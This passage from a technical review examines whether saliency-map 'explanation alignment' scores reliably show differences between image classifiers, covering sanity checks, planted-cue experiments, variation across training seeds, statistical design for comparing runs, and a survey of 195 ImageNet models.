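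One reply in defence of the criticised methods, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), repeated the checks and found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, randomising the last layer alone brought the rank correlation between the original and new maps close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same when they kept the signs, but a much higher correlation when they took absolute values. The comparison without signs is the relevant one for explanation alignment, because Vanilla Gradients drops the sign and Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence.

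The 2021 reply also pointed out that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights, and that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. This weakens the evidence from a pass as much as from a failure, because noisier gradients can change a map even if the method does not track what the network learned.

Another reply to the criticism was to repair the method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that its maps changed much more when the weights were random. For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, the original method's map still showed a recognisable 3, while the modified method's map did not.

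Adebayo and colleagues themselves offered a limited defence of maps that ignore the weights. Untrained convolutional networks already represent images in useful ways, so such a map may still carry information about the architecture. This is a problem when comparing two architectures, because part of a gap in alignment could exist before either model has learned anything.

Researchers still use both checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to models that locate objects as well as naming them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to a new kind of image transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps from before and after the weights were randomized had a low rank correlation, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The check doesn't support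 that strong a conclusion, because it compares a trained network with a random one, which is about the largest difference two networks can have. A method that detects this difference may still miss the difference between two good classifiers.

### Maps of models with known differences

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, set a harder test by comparing two trained networks. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 100,000 images from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, and trained one network to name the object and the other to name the scene.

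As in the MNIST experiment, accuracy on altered images established the true difference between the classifiers. On images without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene classifier's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. When grey replaced the scenes, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object classifier's reached 93.1%.

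Yang and Kim then defined the model contrast score:

MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier)

where G is the average saliency inside the pasted object, over correctly classified images, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is close to a gap in explanation alignment with an object mask as the human reference. A good method should give a large value. Among the methods that produce saliency maps, Grad-CAM gave the largest. Vanilla Gradients gave a low one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, improved on it.

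They also varied the size of the difference by training ten scene classifiers on images in which a dog appeared in every picture of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had a dog, but the dog helps less to identify them as more classes share it. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had it, and made almost no difference from seven onwards. Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog followed this pattern closely, while the saliency from the other methods, including Vanilla Gradients, changed much less.

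Yet Vanilla Gradients did well when Yang and Kim looked at one model at a time. Along with Grad-CAM, it was best at giving a pasted object less saliency than the scenery it covered, which is correct for a scene classifier. A method can therefore rank the regions within each model sensibly and still be poor at showing that two models differ, which is what explanation alignment uses it for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used tasks closer to practice. Their models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees, or named dog breeds. They planted a cue that always appeared with one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to clean images that the model had not assigned to that class, and counted how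 many switched to it. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% did.

One of their comparisons is directly relevant to what a gap in scores means. For images with the tag, they measured how closely each model's map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They again used SSIM, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for Vanilla Gradients were as follows.

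| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Model that does not | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Maps for the models that ignored the tag highlighted it nearly as much as maps for the models that used it, and slightly more for dog breeds. Someone who already suspects that a model uses the tag could therefore take its map as confirmation even if the model ignores the tag.

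They also showed 200 people one type of explanation or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for use. For models that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Warning people about possible cues did not lower the SmoothGrad rating. Only the group that received both a warning and a different tool, TCAV, rejected these models. TCAV tests a model for a concept that the user names.

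In response, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores* that the maps contain more information than this suggests. They first criticized the measurement. In a constructed example, an SSIM-based comparison of a clean and a cue-reliant model gave nearly the same score for perfect maps (0.991) and pure noise (0.996). As an alternative, they trained 100 cue-reliant and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes and computed Integrated Gradients maps for them. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of model from a single map, and tested it on models it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

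On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, it was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, which has rendered solid objects, it was right at least 98.7% of the time for all three. It succeeded there even on images that lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it, where people can see nothing unusual in the maps.

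So maps can differ systematically between models that rely on different things. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 labelled models of each kind, all with the same cue. Explanation alignment reduces each map to its overlap with one region, and these results give no evidence that this overlap is enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

### Different maps without different reliance

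Maps for a single model vary a great deal with the method, so a difference between maps doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in reliance. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied several methods to the same image classifier, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a version of SHAP. Both scored whole segments of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

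The second figure overstates the disagreement, because a rank correlation over all pixels weights the order of thousands of unimportant pixels as heavily as the order of the important ones. Methods can also legitimately differ because they measure different changes to the input. But people who use the maps have no agreed way to choose between methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had run into such disagreements. In a follow-up study, 86% of the responses on how to resolve them amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

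Using one method for every model avoids that choice but doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues studied attention, the weights with which some text models combine the words of an input, which people often display as a saliency map. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed the articles ("a", "an" and "the") in the first half of each review to "the" or "a" according to the label. They changed the articles in the second half in a way unrelated to the label. Only the articles in the first half could help predict the label, and all eleven models they trained were over 97% accurate, so the models must have used those articles. The share of attention on them averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In some runs the attention was concentrated on them, and in others it hardly favoured them.

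The closest test of the question itself is in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026). Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for cases in which nobody knows the correct output, so the tester checks a relation that should hold between outputs instead. In this paper, the relation is that if two models' explanations name different features as the most important, each model should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature.

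Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets, one for predicting house prices and one for predicting wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left Rashomon sets of 16 and 27 models. For each pair of models, they computed explanations on 50 test inputs and then shifted one feature at a time.

| | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine quality, SHAP |
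|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the top features differ | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| Of these, cases that violate the relation | 76% | 72% | 66% |

The relation has two parts, and if each were true half the time by chance, both would hold in a quarter of cases. A violation rate of 76% is therefore about what would be expected if the disagreement between explanations carried no information. For wine quality, LIME's top features almost never differed between models, so the relation could not be tested. Spieker and colleagues warn that such uniformity may come from the explainer and hide real differences between models.

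The explanations gave some information about individual models. For house prices, the rank correlation between a feature's SHAP value and the model's response to a shift in that feature averaged 0.63, against roughly 0 for random attributions. For wine quality it was 0.29. Yang and Kim found the same pattern for Vanilla Gradients, which gave some information about each model but much less about the difference between models. One likely cause is near ties, because when two features matter almost equally to both models, a small error in either explanation is enough to change which feature ranks first.

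It is uncertain how far these results carry over to photographs. The surviving models were all built from decision trees, not neural networks, and the inputs had only 8 or 11 features. Some mismatch was also to be expected, because the impossibility theorems apply to SHAP and concern this kind of local change. The results still count against assuming that equally good models with different explanations work differently.

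### Which cues the maps reveal

The successes in these experiments all involved a visible mark in a fixed place (the coloured square, the hospital tag or the stripe) that the model depended on heavily. The square also lay well away from the digit, so reliance on it moved the salient region off the human reference.

Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of cues, using photographs of pairs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. Then they altered the images in one class by adding a watermark, blurring part of the picture, changing its brightness, shifting its hue or adding noise. Any model with high accuracy had to be using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and for these a faithful map should place nearly all of its saliency in the altered region.

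None of the five methods, which included Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted the cue. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its saliency in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would put 40%. The results depended strongly on the type of alteration, and watermarks were the easiest case. Only for SHAP on watermarks did saliency on the cue rise clearly as a model learned to use it. The methods did less well when a model put an image in the second class because it had no watermark, in which case the map should highlight the empty place where one would have been.

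A possible objection to all tests of this kind is that a trained model may ignore some of the planted features or use other features as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *AttributionLab* and therefore set a network's weights by hand. The objection matters most for scores such as IoU, which fall if a model uses only one letter of a watermark. It matters less here, because the saliency of such a model should still be inside the watermark.

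Saliency methods fail most clearly on blurred backgrounds. In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, every method struggled to show that a model relied on one, even for someone who knew to look for it. A blurred background has no outline and covers much of the picture, so no particular spot stands out. Noise was likewise the hardest of the three cues in *Explainer Divergence Scores* for the trained classifier, though it left traces in the maps.

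The alignment score cannot detect reliance on cues inside the object, such as its colour or texture, because saliency on them still falls inside the human reference, as with the red apples. If Bang and colleagues had coloured the digits to match their labels instead of adding a square, a model that used only colour could have scored as well as one that used shape, or better. Recolouring the digits at random would reveal the difference, but researchers would already have to suspect colour to think of running that test.

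## Repeated training runs and the size of chance differences

Training a neural network involves chance. The software sets the initial weights at random, shuffles the training images, and may switch off random units at each step, a technique called dropout. The same program therefore produces different models when run with different random seeds, the numbers that start its random-number generator. If models that differ only in seed often differ by 0.3 in explanation alignment, chance alone could explain a gap of 0.3 between two architectures.

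The planted-cue experiments used one model per training regime, so they do not show how large chance differences are. But Bang and colleagues also trained three models in the same way.

### Three models from one training regime

Bang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 three times to detect smiles, using the balanced CelebA data from their hair-colour experiment. They compared the Grad-CAM maps with masks of several parts of the face.

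| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Pointing score on the mouth | 0.840 | 0.002 | 0.390 |
| Pointing score on the nose | 0.020 | 0.543 | 0.298 |
| Pointing score on the skin | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| IoU with the mouth | 0.312 | 0.022 | 0.151 |
| IoU with the nose | 0.080 | 0.237 | 0.172 |

They interpret these scores to mean that A relies on the mouth, B mainly on the nose, and C on both. They suggest that a developer who expects people to wear face masks could choose a model that relies on something other than the mouth.

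The maps differ, but perhaps by less than the pointing scores suggest. For an image of the standard size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells. In a close portrait, the mouth and nose lie in neighbouring cells or share one, so a modest change in the Grad-CAM weights can move the most salient point from one feature to the other. The skin mask is much larger and, according to Bang and colleagues, contains the smaller features. With the skin as the human reference, all three pointing scores are above 0.99 and show almost no difference between the models.

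Model B was trained on balanced data and still scored almost as low on the mouth as the deliberately biased model, so a low mouth score does not by itself indicate bias. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the bias experiment used different test photographs and a region built from two annotated points, whereas the reference here is a mask from a separate dataset. For the same reason, the balanced model's score of 0.263 in that experiment cannot serve as a fourth run. Even with identical references, a biased model whose scores followed the same distribution as those of the other three would score lowest of the four a quarter of the time.

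A and B may still rely on different parts of the face. For a question about those two particular models, it matters whether their maps are faithful, but chance in training does not matter. Chance becomes relevant when someone attributes a gap to the architecture or the training regime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, separates the choices developers make for a reason or by convention from arbitrary ones such as the random seed. Developers can learn the effect of an arbitrary choice only by training several models.

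### How far maps differ from run to run

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested how easily one can tell two runs apart by their maps. They trained the same architecture repeatedly, changing only the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, and computed SHAP maps for the test images. For each pair of runs, a and b, they then trained a linear classifier to identify which run a map came from. If its accuracy is M, the separability of the pair and the consistency of the architecture are

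S(a, b) = 2 |M − 0.5|, C = 1 − the average of S(a, b) over pairs

Consistency is 1 when the classifier is guessing (M = 0.5) and 0 when its identification is perfect. On MNIST, the classifier was right about 97% of the time for four convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds.

| Model | Data | Accuracy on the task | Consistency of SHAP maps | Classifier accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
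| Support vector machine | MNIST | 94.1% | 0.94 | 53% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.4% | 0.00 | 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 83% |

Watson and colleagues contrast the chest X-ray networks' 0.33 with the 0.94 of the support vector machine, an older type of classifier. These figures come from different datasets, and the contrast is greater on MNIST alone. The support vector machine is a useful control because its training problem has essentially one solution, so repeated runs give nearly the same model and nearly the same SHAP maps. The variation in the networks' maps therefore probably comes from differences between the trained networks, not from randomness in SHAP.

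Separability does not measure how large the variation is. Suppose that each of MNIST's 784 pixels has slightly different saliency in two runs, and that the shift is a seventh of the pixel's standard deviation from image to image. If the pixels vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier is right with probability

Φ(√784 / (2 × 7)) = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Such shifts would be hard to see in any single map. If they go up in some pixels and down in others, the average overlap with a human mask may hardly change, yet the classifier does as well as it did on the real maps. Cardozo and colleagues set a harder test by using models that their classifier had never seen. A classifier trained on a single pair of models could succeed even if both came from the same regime.

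Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks, not the explanation methods. They checked the quality of the maps with measures including infidelity, the error in a map's predictions of how the output responds to input changes. Consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and with the maps' sensitivity to small input changes (−0.3). They argue that if the explanations are faithful, the trained model is the only remaining source of inconsistency. The checks do not establish that the explanations are faithful, because a weak correlation across about a dozen combinations of model, dataset and method would also appear if all the maps were moderately unfaithful.

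Watson and colleagues observe that two runs differ far more in their inner layers than in their final layers, and they attribute the differences between the maps to this. That cannot be the whole reason for Integrated Gradients, one of their two methods, because it satisfies implementation invariance, which means that it gives identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), separates the sources of chance. They trained pools of 100 models in which only the initial weights varied, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three together. The architectures were ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, for photographs and a simple fully connected network for tables of numbers. From each pool they kept the models

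R(ε) = { f in the pool : accuracy of f ≥ best accuracy in the pool − ε }

for tolerances ε between 0.001 and 0.03. This is an empirical Rashomon set. The full set contains every good model of the given architecture, whereas the empirical one contains only those that a particular training procedure happened to reach.

They then took pairs of models from the set that gave an image the same label, and measured

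overlap = number of features in the top k of both maps / k

with k at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features. Two unrelated maps would share 10% of their top tenth on average. The maps came from Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input.

On tabular data, models with different initial weights had the lowest overlap. Changing only the data order or the dropout left the maps more alike, and changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the initial weights. On photographs, the sources of chance differed much less in their effect. Apicella and colleagues cannot say whether this is due to the data or the architecture, because they used a different architecture for each kind of data. The overlap on photographs was also nearly the same at every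 tolerance, so requiring accuracies to match more closely did not select models with more similar maps.

Apicella and colleagues are more cautious than Watson and colleagues about what the maps show. They write that low overlap is not "conclusive evidence that the models implement different causal mechanisms". Their results also show that equally accurate models can behave differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point from run to run. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two models in the Rashomon set gave different labels. Adding models to the set can raise that share but never lower it, so it is a better measure of disagreement across the whole set than between a typical pair.

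How much runs differ also depends on the kind of model. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict a car's actions from descriptions of traffic scenes and compared how equally good models ranked the input features. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.32 among 100 models built from decision trees and 0.07 among 32 graph neural networks. For 32 models, 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.04 between pairs of models. The measure counts the order of all the features, including those that hardly matter, but the gap between the two results shows that an estimate of chance differences from one architecture may not hold for another.

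### What counts as a separate run

Repeated runs can look misleadingly similar if they share most of their training. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images. They took six networks already trained on other images, froze their weights, and trained a small set of new layers on top of each one ten times. Within four of the architectures, the Grad-CAM maps of the ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99, and within the other two it was 0.85 and 0.78. Agreement between architectures was much weaker, and for a version of occlusion it was near zero on average, except between two closely related networks.

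This is weak evidence that architecture matters more than chance, because each architecture had only one frozen network. The ten versions of each share nearly everything that determines a map, and Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that only the new layers and the split of the data could make the maps vary. Each group of ten therefore counts as one run for a claim about architecture. A second frozen network, trained from scratch with the same architecture, might have disagreed with the first as much as a different architecture did.

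The three smile detectors all started from the same ImageNet weights, so chance differences could come only from the new output layer, the order of the photographs and similar details of fine-tuning. Their scores on the mouth were still very different. Networks trained from scratch might vary even more.

### Different maps from runs that compute the same thing

Runs can also produce different maps with the same outputs. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied vision transformers, which hold a vector for each image patch. They also hold a class token, a vector that collects information from the patches and that the model uses to produce its answer. People often make a map by applying the model's final classifier to each patch vector. Schaffer and colleagues call a map aligned if patches on the object score higher on average than the background, and inverted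 if they score lower.

Researchers trained small transformers to classify a patterned square hidden in random noise, using three seeds for each version of the task. With the same data and settings, some seeds led to aligned maps and others to inverted ones, although the models performed similarly well. They also proved that a simple transformer can give exactly the same optimal outputs with aligned maps, inverted maps or maps that show almost nothing.

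A simplified version with three patches shows how this is possible. The patch with the object holds evidence of 5 for the correct class, and the other two hold 1 each. The class token receives the sum multiplied by α, and the classifier divides by α, so the result is 7 for any α. Each patch vector receives the same multiplied sum but also keeps its own evidence e, so the classifier turns it into 7 + e/α.

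| α | Answer | Map value on the object | Map value on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| −1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7.05 | 7.01 |

The training loss depends only on the answer, so it does not favor one α over another, and the map depends on where a run happens to end. Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient-based maps to future work. The logit shift described by Srinivas and Fleuret has a similar effect on those maps, because the loss does not constrain it either. Some of the variation between runs may therefore reflect real differences in what the models rely on, while some may affect only the maps, and more runs will not separate the two.

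### Splitting the variation into regime, run and image

Repeated runs do show whether a gap between regimes is larger than chance would produce. Let A(g, j, i) be the IoU or pointing result for image i in run j of regime g, where two regimes may also differ in architecture. One can write it as a sum:

A(g, j, i) = M(g) + B(g, j) + C(g, i) + E(g, j, i)

M is the regime's true average, which is what a claim about the regime concerns. B is the amount by which one run departs from that average, with standard deviation τ. C reflects how hard an image is for every run of the regime, with standard deviation ν, and E is what remains, with standard deviation σ. If a researcher scores R runs on the same N images, the average of the results has variance

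τ²/R + ν²/N + σ²/(RN)

More images reduce the second and third terms but not the first. With a million images, a researcher would know one model's score almost exactly but still know little about the next model from the same regime. Similarly, a researcher would learn little about a population's average height by measuring one person a thousand times.

The three smile detectors show how large the first term can be. Their pointing scores on the mouth have a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The usual 95% interval for a mean, based on the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, is

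0.41 ± 4.30 × 0.42/√3 = 0.41 ± 1.04

or −0.63 to 1.45. A pointing score can only lie between 0 and 1, so the interval is twice as wide as the whole scale. IoU does little better, with a mean of 0.16 and an interval from −0.20 to 0.52.

The formula gives impossible values because it assumes a normal distribution, which fits a bounded score poorly. A cruder estimate, based on the median, avoids this assumption. Each run is equally likely to score above or below the regime's median, so all three fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The range from 0.002 to 0.840 therefore contains the median with only 75% confidence.

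If the standard deviation of 0.42 is about right, the standard error of the mean pointing score depends on the design as follows.

| Runs | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.08 |

The MNIST experiment trained one model per regime, and their pointing scores on the digit were 0.699 and 0.048. If its runs varied as much as those of the smile detectors, the difference between two runs of the same regime would have a standard deviation of 0.59, and a gap of 0.65 would not be unusual. They probably vary much less, because the reference is the whole digit rather than a small part of it, but the experiment did not estimate this variation. Each MNIST model took about four minutes to train, so ten more of each kind would have taken about 80 minutes.

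Training runs are not always the main source of uncertainty. For the pointing score on the skin, the standard deviation across the three smile detectors is only 0.003. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations between region scores, computed over a dataset, stayed stable across seeds, even though attribution maps are known to vary from seed to seed. Explanation alignment is also computed over a dataset, so its score may be stable even when the maps are not. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares networks with human brain activity, the choice of images mattered more than the seed. For a brain region involved in recognising objects, the results had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across five seeds. But an interval that allowed for the choice of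 images put the difference between two kinds of network at −0.014 to 0.004, so the close agreement between seeds would have been misleading on its own.

### Designing a comparison

The easiest improvement is to use the same images for both regimes. A small object in a cluttered scene lowers the IoU of almost any model with coarse maps, and taking the difference in IoU image by image cancels this shared effect. Using the same images does not reduce the variation between runs.

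Pairing the runs can help with that, but only if they have something in common. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which provides repeated training runs of the language model BERT, uses the paired design when two procedures share pretraining runs. If a researcher fine-tunes each of ten pretrained networks in two ways, each network's peculiarities affect both of its versions and partly cancel when the two are compared. Giving two runs the same seed number is not enough. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that runs with matching seeds still follow different paths when their training images differ.

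An interval for the difference should then reflect both runs and images. *The MultiBERTs* does this with a bootstrap, which imitates a repetition of the study by resampling its results:

1. Draw runs at random from those available for each regime, allowing repeats. If the runs are paired, draw whole pairs.
2. Draw images in the same way, using the same ones for both regimes.
3. Average the scores for the drawn runs and images, and take the difference between the regimes.
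4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

A common shortcut is to average the runs first and resample only the images or people. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, shows that this can make an interval too narrow. With five seeds averaged first, one effect of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When the calculation also resampled the seeds, the interval widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

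The bootstrap cannot compensate for having too few runs. Three runs allow 27 ordered resamples, one of which consists entirely of the lowest score and one entirely of the highest. Each makes up 3.7% of the resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. For the smile detectors, the interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest, 0.002 to 0.840, and contains the population median with only 75% confidence. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* resamples four runs and says that an interval excluding zero shows agreement among those runs, not significance in general.

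Even perfect agreement among a few runs is weak evidence. If the same regime wins in all n matched pairs, the two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.125 for four pairs, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six, so it takes at least six pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. For unpaired runs, a test that uses only their rank order needs at least four runs per regime. With three per regime, p is 2/20 = 0.10 even if every run from one regime ranks above every run from the other.

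Three runs are nevertheless common. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) trains each of four architectures with three seeds and reports means and standard deviations, which is better than a single run. For one architecture, it replaces a seed that gave a degenerate start. This is reasonable if training has plainly failed, but the rule for discarding runs should be the same for every architecture, and researchers should set it before they see any maps. *CASE* (2025) retrains one architecture, DenseNet-201, with five seeds and finds that its maps distinguish between classes in every run. This is evidence that the property is not an accident of one run. Showing that the architecture differs from others in this respect would call for repeated runs of the others too.

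Comparing models at equal accuracy requires a tolerance for how much their accuracies may differ, as in the definition of the Rashomon set. This tolerance should not be smaller than the error in the measured accuracies. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.1 points selects models partly by luck. Matching can also distort the comparison. If one regime is usually more accurate, the matched sample will contain its weakest runs and the other regime's strongest, which may not be typical of either regime. Reporting alignment for all runs as well as for the matched ones would show whether matching affects the result.

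The number of runs depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, each regime needs roughly

R ≈ 16 τ²/δ²

runs, assuming that both regimes vary equally and that there are plenty of images. With τ = 0.42, this gives about 18 runs per regime for a difference of 0.4, 70 for 0.2 and 280 for 0.1. Each smile detector took about 80 minutes to train, so 70 runs of two regimes would take nearly eight days on the same hardware. With τ = 0.05, four runs per regime would be enough for a difference of 0.1 by this formula, though it is too optimistic for such small numbers and six or so would be safer.

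Researchers therefore need to estimate τ before choosing R, and three runs are too few to estimate it well. For the smile detectors, the data are compatible with a standard deviation as low as 0.22 under the normal assumption, which would cut the required number of runs by almost three quarters. Apicella and colleagues chose their 100 models by checking how stable their results became as they added more. They warn that this number may not suit other questions, and recommend choosing the smallest difference of interest and calculating the number of runs from it.

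The runs discussed so far all use one set of training data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) notes that some methods are more sensitive than others to mislabelled examples or outliers, so a different training set could change which method does better. To account for this, researchers also need to resample the training data and train a new model on each sample, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) does for measures of performance. Otherwise, a difference between two regimes that holds over many seeds is established only for the training set they shared.

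## Surveys of many architectures

Differences in alignment between a few models could be due to chance in which models were chosen, so several groups have compared alignment across many architectures. Bang and colleagues ran the largest survey to use their own score, covering 195 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from TIMM, a public library of vision models. The classifiers had 1 to 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. Bang and colleagues applied Vanilla Gradients to all of them and Grad-CAM to the 150 with convolutional layers, and used ImageNet's bounding boxes as the human reference.

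### Scores for 195 classifiers

The models' IoU scores lay between 0 and 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the salient regions. If the box covers half the picture and the threshold keeps the top 10% of pixels, IoU is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 even when all of those pixels are inside the box. In the same case, a random 10% of pixels would score about 0.09, and a map that marks the whole picture would score 0.5. The survey includes no such baselines, so it is hard to tell how much a given score exceeds that of an uninformative map.

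The survey's appendix lists scores for individual models. The first three networks in the table are not among the 195, and their scores appear to come from Grad-CAM, since no surveyed model scored above 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | IoU | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | Convolutional | 82% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| RegNetX 3.2GF | Convolutional | 81% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
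| RegNetY 1.6GF | Convolutional | 81% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CaiT-S24 | Transformer | 85% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| ResNeSt-269 | Convolutional | 85% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV3 Small (minimal) | Convolutional | 63% | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Bang and colleagues present the first three as evidence that similarly accurate models reason differently. The maps certainly differ, since by the triangle inequality the salient regions of ConvNeXt Tiny and RegNetY are at least 0.22 apart on average. Region size can't fully explain this, because the pointing score doesn't depend on it and also differs by 0.21. The gap in IoU is also about twice the largest gap among the three smile detectors when the reference is the skin, the mask most like a box around the object. But each of the three networks comes from a single training run, and they differ in size as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.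 No one covered the background to test whether ConvNeXt Tiny depends on it more than the other two do.

MobileNetV3, the least accurate model in the table, scores higher than ResNeSt, which is 22 percentage points more accurate. Bang and colleagues noticed that MobileNetV3's maps were less focused than its score suggested. They attribute the high score to the boxes, which tend to cover large regions.

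Across the survey, IoU and the pointing score ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Bang and colleagues conclude that the two measures are interchangeable for relative comparisons. That is reasonable for broad trends but less safe for a particular pair of models. If the scores were normally distributed, that correlation would mean that the two measures rank roughly 14% of pairs in opposite orders. CaiT, for example, has a lower IoU than ResNeSt but a higher pointing score.

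Bang and colleagues also tested whether alignment predicts how well a model's features transfer to a new task. They fed the output of each model's second-to-last layer to a simple classifier, trained it on one example per class from CIFAR-100, and found no correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the model's explanation alignment. They had expected one because they reasoned that a model that reasons as people do should generalise as people do. They suggest that the score may not predict generalisation, or that CIFAR-100, whose small pictures usually contain a single object, is too easy a test. Mixing architectures whose scores are on different scales could also hide a relationship within each type.

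### Why transformer scores are on a different scale

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks in the survey, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two types directly. With Vanilla Gradients, transformer maps often consist of rectangular blocks, while convolutional maps vary more smoothly.

The blocks come from the first step of the computation. A vision transformer multiplies the pixels xₚ of each patch, often 16 by 16 of them, by the same matrix W to get a vector zₚ = Wxₚ + b. The gradient for the pixels is therefore

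∂s/∂xₚ = Wᵀ ∂s/∂zₚ

If the class score is insensitive to a patch's vector, every pixel in the patch is dark, while the next patch may be bright throughout. In most convolutional networks the filters overlap, so neighbouring pixels affect the score through many of the same units and have more similar gradients. The threshold then selects differently shaped regions for the two types of network, even if both depend on the same part of the picture.

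Bang and colleagues recommend a saliency method designed for transformers and advise using the same method for every model. A study that compares transformers with convolutional networks can't easily do both.

### Three architectures and eye tracking

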